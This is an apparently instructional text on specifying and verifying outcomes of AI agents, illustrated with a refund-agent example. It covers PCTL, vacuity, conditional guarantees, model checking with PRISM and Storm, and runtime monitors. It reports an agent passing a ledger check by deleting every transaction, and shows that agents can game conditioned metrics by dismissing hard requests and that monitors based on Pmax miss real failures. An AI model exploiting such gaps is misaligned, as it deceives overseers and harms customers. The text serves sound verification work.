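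A verifier's approval is weak evidence that a specification is strong. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications that models and older tools had derived from code and a verifier had accepted. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition.

Asking a model several times helps only partly, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. One task that Dai and colleagues used is to find the last position at which a list decreases, or to return −1 if it never does. Five of one model's 30 attempts were right, but eight made the same error of accepting −1 even when the list did decrease, so a vote would have chosen that error.

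One remedy is to have the model write the specification in two artificial languages with different structures, and to accept it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share of specifications that passed the tests for both correctness and strength rose from 21% to 52% on an easier benchmark and from 9% to 50% on a harder one. But the method accepted a specification for only about 30% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones, averaged over the models tested.

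Showing a model an existing program can make its specification worse if the program is wrong. Wang and colleagues gave three models a requirement together with a program, without telling them whether the program met it. The models wrote a well-formed specification that was faithful to the requirement for only about a quarter of the 903 wrong programs. When a wrong program passed verification, it was usually because the model had copied the bug into the specification. GPT-5.5 did this 27 times, compared with 6 cases in which its specification was merely too weak. A shop that drafted its refund outcome from an agent's past runs could approve double payments in the same way.

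Models also struggle with notations for whole systems and plans. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 models on TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems, and found that at most 8.6% of the results were semantically correct. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the planning language PDDL kept the intended meaning.

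Many of the models in these studies are small or no longer current, and Wang and colleagues turned reasoning off, so the best models at the end of 2026 probably do better. But most of the tasks concern single functions, where the postcondition can focus on a return value, while an agent's written outcome also has to cover the agent's effects on everything else.

### True outcomes and believed outcomes

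Even with a well-written outcome, an agent can judge whether it has finished only from its beliefs. Under GOAL's default rule, blind commitment, a mistaken belief that a goal has been achieved is enough to end it. The program itself can cause this mistake, because de Boer and colleagues define each ordinary action as an update to the agent's beliefs. If the update for "pay" adds the belief "refunded", the agent drops the goal as soon as it has carried out the action, whether or not the bank has moved any money. The agent can't adopt the goal again until something corrects the belief.

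The opposite error is also possible. An agent that doesn't know its payment went through may pay again, which makes a true outcome false.

A designer can create the same gap by writing the outcome in terms of what the agent sees. For example, "the payment tool returned 'success'" describes a message, and it can be true even when the customer hasn't received the money. It is safer to define the outcome by the bank's record and have the agent read that record before it closes the request. But records can also be wrong or misread, as with the SLEEP clause in the CVE-Bench log, and these errors will affect any success rate the shop measures from them.

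### Inspecting and correcting the outcome

A defender of explicit conditions can reply that anyone can at least read a written predicate, notice what is missing and add it, as in the refund table. If the agent has only the instruction "handle refunds properly", there is no particular line to correct.

People are bad at reading formulas. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 participants temporal logic specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The participants had to judge whether each specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid" and were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but presenting the formulas as English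 text or as decision trees made no significant difference.

Expert reviewers can also miss flaws in a specification. Lahiri describes one they had labelled "strong", for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. An empty list satisfies both requirements for any inputs. Automated testing with altered results exposed this flaw and other errors that human labelling had missed.

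Inspection works better with concrete cases. "Remove duplicates" could turn the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4 or into 1, 3, 4, and a user can choose between these without reading any logic. A system called TiCoder looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different results and asks the user which result is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers, those using TiCoder judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time, compared with 40% without it.

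Disagreement between specifications can also suggest what to ask the user. One task Dai and colleagues examined was to decide whether a word or any rotation of it occurs inside another word. The description didn't mention the case where the word to look for is empty. For that case, the model mostly answered "no" in one artificial language and always answered "yes" in the other, which pointed to a decision that only the user could make.

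*Safe Autoformalization* (2026) looks for both sufficient and necessary conditions for the intended outcome. For the refund, "the customer has received a payment" is necessary but not sufficient. The method relies on an oracle to judge what follows from the natural-language text, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of those judgements.

The reply is therefore strongest when people inspect examples. The shop's owner could look at a double payment, a refund in store credit and a wiped account, and decide whether each is acceptable. But nobody can ask the owner about the email to a stranger until someone has thought of it.

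## What the probability in a guarantee refers to

The refund agent's guarantee is that once R holds, D follows within 4 steps with probability at least 0.95. People who agree on R and D can still disagree about what the 0.95 refers to. It could apply to each request, to a whole day of requests, or to an average over easy and hard requests. An agent that meets the guarantee under one of these readings can fall far short of it under another.

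### The probability operator in PCTL

PCTL has state formulas, which are true or false of a state, and path formulas, which are true or false of a trace. The basic path formulas are X φ, φ U ψ and a version with a time limit, φ U≤k ψ, where φ and ψ are state formulas. F≤k ψ is short for "true U≤k ψ". The probability operator turns a path formula α into a state formula:

P≥p[α] is true in state s if a trace starting in s satisfies α with probability at least p.

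Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* also describes a form without a threshold, P=?[α], which gives the probability itself. In the refund chain, P=?[F≤4 D] is about 0.96 in R, 0.99 in V and 0 in W, so P≥0.95[F≤4 D] is true in R and V but false in W.

### Per activation or per run

The designer can put the operator in two places:

- **Per activation:** G(R → P≥0.95[F≤4 D]). Whenever a request is open, the probability of a refund within four steps is at least 0.95.
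- **Per run:** P≥0.95[G(R → F≤4 D)]. With probability at least 0.95, the whole run contains no late or missing refund.

Strictly, PCTL allows neither formula as written. The first needs P≥1[...] around it, because a G must be inside a probability operator. The second has an F directly inside a G, so it is an LTL formula with a probability attached. Model checkers (programs that test formulas against a model) can also handle formulas of this kind.

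The two readings give the same number for the single request in the refund chain, but they differ when a run contains more requests. Suppose a run is a day with 20 requests, each of which succeeds with probability 0.96 independently of the others. The per-activation formula is true, but the probability that all 20 succeed is 0.96²⁰, or about 0.44, so the per-run formula is false. To satisfy the per-run formula, the agent would need a success probability of about 0.9974 on each request. With 100 requests at 0.96, the probability of a run without a failure is under 2%, and if requests keep arriving forever, it is 0. A per-run guarantee therefore needs to state the length of the run.

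The figure of 0.44 also depends on the 20 requests failing independently. If they can share causes of failure, the probability that all succeed could be anywhere from 0.20, when no two ever fail on the same day, to 0.96, when they all fail together.

A manager might instead mean that the agent refunds at least 95% of the day's requests on time. With 20 requests a day, that allows at most one failure, and the agent meets this target on about 81% of days.

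Customers care about their own requests, so the per-activation reading suits refunds. The per-run reading suits failures that must not happen even once, such as the shop sending out bank details.

### Goals that never apply

Both formulas are true if no request ever opens. Logicians say that such a formula holds vacuously. This matters more once probabilities are involved, because a formula can be partly vacuous. Suppose a small shop treats each day as a run, 90% of days bring no request, and the agent fails half of the requests that do arrive, at most one a day. The per-run probability is

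0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95,

so an agent that fails every second customer meets the guarantee. The per-activation formula catches this agent, since its success probability in R is only 0.5.

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes testing for vacuity by replacing part of a formula and checking whether the verdict changes. Replacing "F≤4 D" with "false" in the refund formula leaves G ¬R, which means "no request ever opens". This formula holds with probability 0.90, so refunds contribute only 0.05 of the 0.95.

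An agent can also make a check vacuous by its own actions. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, describe a task in which an agent had to repair a ledger that didn't balance. The check required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. The agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, because an empty ledger balances and a statement about "every transaction" is true when there are none. The prompt forbade deleting rows, but nothing enforced that rule. Bhardwaj et al. found 47 vacuous checks in their own catalogue of agent tasks, all of which had passed review. Reviewers miss such checks because each line is correct on its own.

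Their remedy is to check first that the thing being checked exists. The repaired ledger check lists the original transactions and requires that none has disappeared. The shop could do the same by recording each request's number when it arrives, somewhere the agent can't access.

For probabilities, the usual remedy is to condition on activation:

P[α | β] = P[α and β] / P[β].

With "a request opens" as β, the small shop's agent scores 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5. *Conditional Probabilities over Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (Andrés and van Rossum) adds a conditional probability operator to PCTL. *Computing Conditional Probabilities* (Klein and Klüppelholz, 2017) reports on an implementation in the model checker PRISM.

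Conditioning doesn't remove the problem completely. If β has probability 0, the fraction is undefined. For an MDP, Andrés and van Rossum set the minimum to 1 when no policy can make β happen, which makes every "at least p" claim true by default. The designer has to check separately that requests can open.

Conditioning also rewards an agent for keeping hard cases out of the count. Consider a refund version of one of Andrés and van Rossum's examples, with its free parameter set to 0.2. Three quarters of requests are easy, and the agent always refunds them. If it examines the hard quarter properly, half turn out to be valid and it refunds 60% of those. If it dismisses them, only a tenth are recorded as valid and it refunds none. Among requests recorded as valid, the first policy succeeds 94.3% of the time and the second 96.8%, so only the policy that dismisses hard requests meets the 95% threshold.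 The activation condition should therefore depend on facts the agent can't change, such as the order and the date of the customer's request.

### Where the number comes from

A success probability of 0.96 can have four different sources.

The probability in a guarantee can come from several sources. The agent may choose at random, as a language model does when it samples its replies. The environment may be random, as when a tool times out. The tasks may vary, so that the agent always succeeds on some requests and always fails on others. Finally, the person assessing the agent may be unsure how good it is.

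All four can give the same 0.96 for one request drawn at random. The table shows extreme cases in which the whole 4% comes from one kind of source.

| Source of the 4% failure | All 20 requests succeed | A second try at a failed request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh chance on every try, in the agent or the environment | 44% | 96% |
| 4% of requests are impossible for this agent | 44% | 0% |
| The assessor is 96% sure that the agent always works and 4% sure that it never does | 96% | 0% |

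Retrying helps only in the first case. In the second, the shop should send the impossible requests to a person. In the third, a single test would resolve the uncertainty.

An agent can also be uncertain whether an action's precondition holds. *Probabilistic Agent Programs* (Dix, Nanni and Subrahmanian, 2008) covers this case, using the example of an image program that identifies a vehicle as one type of tank with 60–70% probability and as another with 20–45%. Similarly, the refund agent might be unsure whether a request is valid because the receipt is blurred. The probability that the request is valid describes the present state, so it is separate from the 0.96, which describes what happens next.

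Designers often don't know the probabilities of what an environment will do. Kwiatkowska and Parker recommend modelling such an environment as an open choice in an MDP, with no assigned probabilities. A guarantee that holds for every possible choice covers the worst case, so designers don't have to invent probabilities.

### The worst starting state and the average one

The activation condition R covers many database states, and the agent may do better in some than in others. Suppose 90% of requests are for card payments, which the agent refunds on time with probability 0.98, and 10% are for bank transfers, with probability 0.78. The average is

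0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.78 = 0.96.

The agent meets the 0.95 guarantee on average, but not for every starting state, because the probability is only 0.78 for customers who paid by bank transfer. The per-activation formula is false here because it requires the probability to meet the threshold in every reachable state where R holds, however rare.

The average is easier to measure because the shop can count successes among past requests, but it holds only for that mix of requests. If bank transfers rise to 20% of requests, the average falls to 0.94 and the agent misses the guarantee, even though the agent has not changed.

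A model can hide this problem by treating different cases as one state. The refund chain has a single state R for all open requests, so if the shop estimated its probabilities from past cases, they are averages over card payments and bank transfers. "Every state" in the per-activation formula covers only the states the model distinguishes, so the formula is true of this chain but false of a more detailed one that separates the two payment methods.

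### A number in place of the precondition

A Hoare triple has a precondition that is true or false of the starting state. When a program makes random choices, the starting state usually determines only how likely the postcondition is to hold. In the early 1980s Kozen therefore replaced both conditions with functions that assign a number to each state. In *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems*, McIver and Morgan developed this into a method for proving programs correct.

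The central definition is the weakest preexpectation, in the form that Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2020), in *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs*, give it. For a program C, a numerical function f and a starting state s,

wp⟦C⟧(f)(s) = the expected value of f in the final state when C starts in s.

The function [Q] is 1 where the postcondition Q is true and 0 where it is false, and wp⟦C⟧([Q])(s) is the probability that C, started in state s, finishes in a state where Q holds. Runs that never finish add nothing to this probability, so Hoare's division program gets the value 0 when y is 0, even though its triple is correct.

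The following two-line program tries once to verify a request and once to pay. The notation {A} [0.9] {B} means "do A with probability 0.9, otherwise do B", and "skip" means "do nothing".

```
{verified := 1} [0.9] {verified := 0}
if (verified = 1) { {paid := 1} [0.95] {skip} } else {skip}
```

The postcondition is paid = 1. The calculation starts from the end, taking a weighted average at each random choice.

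1. Before the second line, a verified request has the value 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × [paid = 1]. An unverified one has the value [paid = 1], because nothing more happens to it.
2. Before the first line, the value is 0.9 × (0.95 + 0.05 × [paid = 1]) + 0.1 × [paid = 1], which simplifies to 0.855 + 0.145 × [paid = 1].

If the customer hasn't been paid yet, the probability is 0.855, the same as the refund chain's probability of going from R to D in two steps. If the customer has already been paid, it is 1. To guarantee the postcondition, an ordinary precondition would have to be "the customer has already been paid", which is useless to someone waiting for a refund.

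A designer can turn the numbers back into a true-or-false precondition by choosing a threshold and collecting the states whose numbers meet it. At a threshold of 0.85, every starting state of the two-line program qualifies, but at 0.95 only those in which the customer has already been paid do. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness* (2012) applies this approach to computer security.

When a choice is left open, a guarantee needs a convention for which option's probability to use. Suppose either of two payment services could handle the request, one succeeding with probability 0.95 and the other with 0.90. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (2026) takes the minimum over such a choice, which gives 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81 for an unpaid customer. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) takes the maximum, which gives 0.855.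 The minimum is right if the environment picks the service, and the maximum is right if the agent picks the more reliable one.

Preexpectations and PCTL express slightly different properties. A preexpectation gives a value for each starting state, so one calculation supports both a worst-case guarantee and an average over any mix of requests. But it takes only the final state into account, so expressing a deadline again requires a step counter.

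### How suitable the environment is

Checking an agent against a fixed threshold doesn't show whether the agent or its surroundings caused a failure. Novák and Jamroga propose measures that help distinguish the two. They define the minimal certainty of fulfilment as the probability that an agent program reaches a given goal from the worst state of the environment. An environment is "ideal" for that program and goal if the minimal certainty is 1, "manageable" if it is above 0, and "hopeless" if it is 0. The outdoors is manageable for a robot that follows a fixed path, but a crowded place could be hopeless because people keep getting in the way.

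The worst state is chosen from all states, including those where the goal doesn't apply. With F≤4 D as the goal, the refund environment counts as hopeless because the agent can't recover from W. With R → F≤4 D as the goal, only R matters, and the minimal certainty is 0.96. Novák and Jamroga also incorrectly treat "hopeless" as equivalent to having probability 0 in every state, since F≤4 D has probability 0 in W but 0.96 in R.

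Their impact metric compares the real environment with an idealised one in which every action has its intended effect. They build the idealised environment by deleting all transitions in which an action fails and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. The impact is the minimal certainty in the idealised environment minus that in the real one.

In the refund agent's idealised environment, verification always leads from R to V and payment always leads from V to D, so the goal has probability 1. The impact is therefore 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, and failed actions account for the entire shortfall. Suppose instead that the agent waits three steps before it starts. Even if every action works, the refund arrives on the fifth step, so the probability is 0 in both environments and the impact is 0. Checking the probability against a threshold of 0.95 would show that the agent failed, but not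 why. Better tools would not help this agent, and the designer has to change its program.

### Comparison with the best possible agent

A threshold of 0.95 may be impossible in a difficult environment and undemanding in an easy one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, measure an agent against the best that any agent could do. Their bounded agent has a failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth n. For every goal ψ of depth at most n, it must satisfy

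P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest probability with which any policy achieves ψ).

The depth is the number of subgoals the agent has to achieve one after another. Goals can also offer alternatives. In their example, a maintenance robot may repair a machine, which takes a fixed sequence of actions, or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot can choose whichever is more likely to work, and the standard compares its overall probability of success with the best possible.

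With δ = 0.02, if an unreliable payment service limits every agent to refunding at most 60% of requests on time, an agent that manages 59% meets the relative standard but fails the 0.95 threshold. If a perfect agent could refund 99.9% on time, the relative standard requires about 97.9%, so an agent that manages 95% fails it despite passing the threshold. An agent with δ = 0 may still fail 40% of the time if no agent could do better, so δ is not the probability of failure.

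The relative standard is good for judging an agent's skill, but it is a poor promise to a customer, who still doesn't have the money even if the best possible agent would have failed too. It also requires an estimate of what the best agent could achieve. And it too can be vacuous, since every agent meets it when no policy can achieve the goal.

Unlike a threshold on one goal, the definition covers a whole family of goals, and Richens and colleagues derive a strong result from this. They prove that anyone who can query a bounded agent's policy with goals of depth greater than 1 can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from its choices. The method offers the agent two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues, which shows roughly which is more likely to succeed. For a transition with true probability q, the error is at most

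√(2q(1 − q) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With q = 0.95, δ = 0.04 and n = 101, this is about 0.03. The proof does not work for agents that are competent only at goals about the next step. A second theorem shows that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

The result assumes that the agent observes the full state and that every state is reachable from every other. The refund chain violates the second assumption because D and W are final. The definition of a bounded agent still makes sense there, but the theorem doesn't apply.

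## Computing the probability from a model

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a complete Markov chain or MDP satisfies a property such as F≤4 D. It solves equations instead of running the agent. The refund chain is small enough to solve by hand.

### The refund chain without a deadline

Let x_R be the probability that a request in R is eventually refunded, and x_V the same probability from V. State D has the value 1 and W has the value 0. The value of any other state is the average of its next states' values, weighted by the transition probabilities:

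x_R = 0.90 x_V + 0.08 x_R

x_V = 0.95 + 0.04 x_R

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.884 x_R = 0.855, so x_R is about 0.967 and x_V about 0.989. The other 3.3% of requests end in a wrong payment, because no request can move between R and V forever.

A larger model has one such reachability equation for every state. These equations don't always have a unique solution. For example, W leads only to itself, so its equation is x_W = x_W, which any number satisfies. A model checker therefore first searches the graph for states with no path to the outcome and sets their values to 0.

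### The refund chain with a deadline

With a deadline, the value also depends on how many steps are left. If x_R(k) is the probability of reaching D from R within k steps, then

x_R(k) = 0.90 x_V(k−1) + 0.08 x_R(k−1)

x_V(k) = 0.95 + 0.04 x_R(k−1)

and both values are 0 when k is 0. Each row of the table follows from the one above it.

| Steps allowed | From R | From V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.950 |
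| 2 | 0.855 | 0.950 |
| 3 | 0.923 | 0.984 |
| 4 | 0.960 | 0.987 |

The agent meets the 0.95 requirement with four steps and misses it with three. Extending the deadline further would gain little, since the probability without a deadline is only 0.967. To promise 0.97, the shop would have to reduce wrong payments.

### Some policy or every policy

The chain describes an agent that always verifies a request before paying. Suppose the agent can also pay at once in R, which leads to D with probability 0.90 and to W with probability 0.10. The model is now an MDP, and the probability of a timely refund depends on the policy. To find the highest probability, the calculation takes the better of the two actions at every step:

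m_R(k) = max(0.90, 0.90 m_V(k−1) + 0.08 m_R(k−1))

m_V(k) = 0.95 + 0.04 m_R(k−1)

| Steps left in R | Verify, then act as well as possible | Pay at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | **0.90** |
| 2 | **0.927** | 0.90 |
| 3 | **0.962** | 0.90 |
| 4 | **0.965** | 0.90 |

The best policy verifies while at least two steps are left and pays at once only on the last step, when verifying would certainly miss the deadline. This raises the four-step probability from 0.960 to 0.965. It also slightly raises the share of wrong payments within four steps, from 3.27% to 3.32%, an increase that the formula F≤4 D does not account for.

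Replacing "max" with "min" gives the lowest probability, 0.90, which occurs when the agent pays on the first step. So at least one policy meets the 0.95 requirement, but not all do. That is enough for a designer who can choose the policy. If the shop doesn't know how the agent will choose, it needs every policy to meet the requirement, so it would have to remove the option to pay on the first step before it could promise 0.95.

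With three steps allowed, the best policy reaches a probability of 0.962, which meets the 0.95 requirement, but the present agent, which always verifies, reaches only 0.923.

If the agent's policy is known, applying it to the MDP gives a Markov chain that a model checker can analyze. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how the tool COOL-MC builds this chain. Starting from the initial state, it queries the policy for an action in each state it reaches and adds only the states that action can lead to, so it doesn't build the parts of the MDP that the policy never reaches.

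A small change in the agent's behavior can determine whether it meets the guarantee. Suppose the agent usually verifies, but pays immediately with probability 0.1 whenever a request is in R. Its four-step probability is 0.954, which is high enough. If it pays immediately with probability 0.2 instead, the four-step probability falls to 0.948, which is too low.

### Combining a response formula with the model

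The calculations so far follow one request to its end. Checking the response formula G(R → F≤4 D) on a whole run requires tracking whether a refund is still owed and how much time remains. An automaton, a small machine that reads a trace one state at a time, can do this.

For this formula, the automaton needs six states: "nothing owed", the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the steps left, and "failed".

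1. If nothing is owed and the automaton reads R, it moves to 4.
2. If a refund is owed and it reads D, it returns to "nothing owed".
3. If a refund is owed and it reads anything else, the number drops by 1. From 1, it drops to "failed", where the automaton stays.

One counter is enough even if R recurs, because the oldest unanswered R has the earliest deadline, and a D that answers it also answers any R that occurred in between. With several customers, each request needs its own automaton.

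The checker then builds a product, a model whose states are pairs of a model state and an automaton state. The product moves from (R, 4) to (V, 3) with probability 0.90, to (R, 3) with 0.08 and to (W, 3) with 0.02. From (V, 3) it moves to (D, nothing owed) with probability 0.95. The automaton must be deterministic, so that its current state and the model state it reads determine exactly one next automaton state. Every transition in the model then has one counterpart in the product with the same probability.

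There are 24 possible pairs, but a run from R can reach only 12 if the checker merges all the failed pairs into one. Because the product reduces a question about a whole trace to one about reaching a state, the probability of satisfying the formula is the probability of never reaching "failed", which is again 0.960.

Products also simplify the best policy. On the original MDP, that policy has to count steps because the best action in R depends on the time. Volk and colleagues note that properties with such bounds generally need policies with memory. On the product, the policy needs only the current pair. The agent pays at once in (R, 1) and verifies in R otherwise.

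Without a deadline, the automaton needs only two states, "owed" and "nothing owed", and a run satisfies G(R → F D) if it is in "nothing owed" infinitely often. With probability 1, a run of a finite chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it visits each of them infinitely often. The refund chain has two such groups, D alone and W alone, and only D leaves nothing owed. The probability that the formula holds is therefore the probability of reaching D, 0.967.

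The per-activation formula G(R → P≥0.95[F≤4 D]) needs no such automaton. The checker computes the probability of F≤4 D from each state, marks the states where it is at least 0.95, and checks that every reachable R state is marked.

### PRISM and Storm

PRISM and Storm are two widely used probabilistic model checkers. Both accept models in the PRISM language, in which each line gives an action, the condition under which it is available, and its possible results. The refund MDP takes only a few lines:

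```
mdp
module refund
  s : [0..3] init 0;   // 0=R, 1=V, 2=D, 3=W
  [verify]   s=0 -> 0.90:(s'=1) + 0.08:(s'=0) + 0.02:(s'=3);
  [pay_now]  s=0 -> 0.90:(s'=2) + 0.10:(s'=3);
  [pay]      s=1 -> 0.95:(s'=2) + 0.04:(s'=0) + 0.01:(s'=3);
  [finished] s>=2 -> 1:true;
endmodule
label "D" = (s=2);
```

The query `Pmax=? [F<=4 "D"]` returns the highest four-step probability, 0.965, and `Pmin=? [F<=4 "D"]` returns the lowest, 0.90. Storm can also return the policy that achieves the best value and apply it to the model, so the designer can check the policy's other properties. Volk and colleagues do this for their orchard game. The policy that is best for winning has a 0.77 probability of collecting all the cherries before the raven arrives, compared with 0.91 for a policy chosen only to do that.

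Model checkers have several ways of solving the equations. One is linear programming, which minimises a sum subject to inequalities. For the refund MDP without a deadline, it would minimise x_R + x_V subject to

x_R ≥ 0.90, x_R ≥ 0.90 x_V + 0.08 x_R and x_V ≥ 0.95 + 0.04 x_R,

with one inequality for each action. The answer for x_R is again 0.967, because without a deadline the agent should always verify. Policy iteration starts with any policy and keeps replacing actions with better ones until nothing improves. The default in both tools, according to *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), is value iteration.

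### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration starts with 0 for every state except the outcome and applies the equations repeatedly. On the refund chain it produces the same numbers as the deadline table, 0.855, 0.923, 0.960 and so on, and approaches 0.967. The algorithm stops after K rounds if the deadline is K steps, with an answer that is exact apart from rounding, but it needs another stopping rule if there is no deadline.

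The usual rule is to stop when a round changes no value by more than some small ε. This works well for the refund chain, where the algorithm with ε = 0.001 stops after seven rounds with an error of about 0.0001.

Stopping when the value changes by less than ε can also give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a request is stuck in an outage that has a one-in-a-million chance of ending at each step. When the outage ends, the customer gets the refund in 90% of cases and a wrong payment in the other 10%, so the true probability of a refund is 0.9. The first round raises the computed value only from 0 to 0.0000009. If ε is one in a million, the algorithm stops there and returns a refund probability of almost zero.

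Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) write in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that results can be arbitrarily wrong for this reason, however small ε is. *Sound Value Iteration* reports that the problem affects practical benchmarks as well as invented cases.

Interval iteration solves this problem by running a second calculation that starts from 1. The first calculation gives lower bounds and the second gives upper bounds, and the algorithm stops only when they are close together. After four rounds on the refund chain, the bounds for R are 0.960 and 0.967. The upper bound is the probability that the request has not ended in a wrong payment within four steps. In the outage example, the bounds after one round are almost 0 and almost 1, so it is clear that neither can be taken as the answer. It takes about 14 million rounds to bring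 them within a millionth of each other.

Loops where the agent can stay forever need special treatment. If the agent had a "wait" action that left a request in R, the upper bound on the best probability would stay at 1, because waiting preserves the previous value. Interval iteration therefore merges such loops before it starts. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) gets a lower bound from ordinary value iteration, then guesses an upper bound and tests it. This is often fast but may take many attempts.

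The repaired algorithms can also contain mistakes. Kohlen and colleagues found an omission in one algorithm's published pseudocode that showed up on only one of 78 benchmark models. They used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify interval iteration down to its floating-point code. On 49 benchmark problems with between a million and 100 million states, the verified code was about as fast as unverified versions. The proof does not yet cover the program that reads the model or the step that merges loops.

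A checker can also give evidence for each answer separately. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, had Storm produce certificates that a small, verified program can check. For an upper bound, the certificate is a list of claimed values, and the test is that one round of the equations raises none of them. Take the claim that the refund probability is at most 0.97 from R and 0.99 from V:

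- From R: 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.08 × 0.97 = 0.9686, which is below 0.97.
- From V: 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.97 = 0.9888, which is below 0.99.

The claim is therefore correct, and checking it took one line per state. For a lower bound, the certificate must also show that every state with a positive value has a path to the outcome. Without this requirement, the false claim that W has the value 1 would pass the corresponding test, because W leads only to itself.

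Chatterjee and colleagues certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Ordinary interval iteration often produced invalid certificates, probably because of rounding. Checking the certificates also exposed bugs during development. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took under a minute, while those with more than ten million usually exceeded the 15-minute limit.

### The number of states

Models can quickly grow past ten million states. If 20 refund requests are open at once and each can be in one of four states, there are 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Giving each request its own deadline would multiply that number further.

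If the shop doesn't need to tell requests apart, it can shrink the model by recording only how many are in each of the four states, which gives 1,771 combinations. Bisimulation minimisation automates this kind of reduction by merging states that behave in the same way. In the orchard game, it reduced the number of states by 95%. Storm can also store the model as a decision diagram, a compact graph that stores repeated parts only once. The full game has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions, and a diagram with 946 nodes represents all the transitions.

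These methods depend on regularity. A database with thousands of customers has some regularity because many requests follow the same procedure, but conversation histories have much less because nearly every one is different.

### Intervals for uncertain probabilities

The refund calculation treats 0.90 and 0.95 as exact, but a shop would have to estimate them. In an interval model, each transition has a range of possible probabilities. The checker computes the best and worst results over all values in those ranges for which the probabilities leaving each state add up to 1.

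Suppose each probability of a wrong payment in the refund chain could be off by 0.01, and every other transition probability out of R and V by 0.02. In the worst case, verification succeeds with probability 0.88 and payment with 0.93, and the four-step probability is 0.935. In the best case it is 0.984. The estimate of 0.960 is above the 0.95 threshold but the worst case is below it, so the shop can't promise 0.95 until it has narrower ranges.

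Small uncertainties in a model's probabilities can affect the result more than the agent's decisions do. Volk and colleagues let the probability of each side of the die in the orchard game vary between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The player's best chance of winning had been 0.63, and it now ranged from 0.43 in the worst case to 0.80 in the best. They found that this uncertainty had a much larger effect than the player's strategy.

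An agent may also be unsure which state it is in. Partially observable MDPs describe this by letting a policy depend only on what the agent has observed. In one version of the orchard game, someone secretly removes fruit before the game starts. The best achievable probability of winning is 0.666 for a player who knows the true state and 0.660 for one who doesn't. Checking such models is undecidable in general, which means no algorithm can answer every question about them, so Storm computes upper and lower bounds on the probability.

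### Model checking for language-model agents

Language models give a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so one can in principle build a Markov chain from their output, in which each state is the text so far. This is difficult because there are thousands of possible tokens at every step.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep only the most likely tokens, stopping when their total probability reaches a threshold α or there are k of them. The remaining probability goes to a terminal state that stands for all other continuations. A separate program scores each text on a property such as sentiment or gendered words, and Storm computes the probability of reaching a given score.

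In one test, the text began "The player won because" and the model Mistral-7B added five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. The chain had about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check. The probability that the text leaned towards male terms was 0.0365, compared with 0.0030 for female terms.

These numbers are exact for the shortened chain but only lower bounds for the language model. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep about 33% (0.8⁵), and the discarded texts could also contain gendered words. Shortening the chain can have little effect on the result. For two tokens from Gemma-2B, limiting k to 9 instead of 32,000 reduced the chain from 9,637 states to 499 and changed the result only from 0.005 to 0.004. But a single tool call by the refund agent would usually be longer than five tokens, and a different prompt needs a new chain. Replacing "player"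 with a near-synonym changed the result considerably.

Another approach models the agent's actions rather than its tokens. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) presents a proof of concept that records each step of a running agent as a state, an action and a next state. It estimates the transition probabilities from how often each step has occurred, and keeps updating them. It periodically passes the resulting MDP to Storm and can raise an alarm if a probability Storm computes crosses a threshold.

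Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs using 14 tools. The states are stages such as "Understand the bug" and "Try to fix the bug". After forming a hypothesis, the agent might search the code 75% of the time and look for similar function calls 25% of the time. AgentGuard can then estimate the chance of a fix and the expected number of cycles. A very high number of cycles suggests the agent is stuck in a loop.

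The example uses Pmax to predict success, but Pmax is the probability of success under the best policy, which the agent may not follow. For a refund agent that pays immediately with probability 0.2, Pmax is 0.965 but the actual probability is 0.948, so an alarm set at 0.95 would not go off. The monitor would need to include the agent's own action frequencies in the model and check the resulting Markov chain.

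AgentGuard also relies on developers to define the states by hand. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) derives them from recorded traces instead. *ProbGuard* (2025) also learns a Markov chain from traces and uses it to predict violations.

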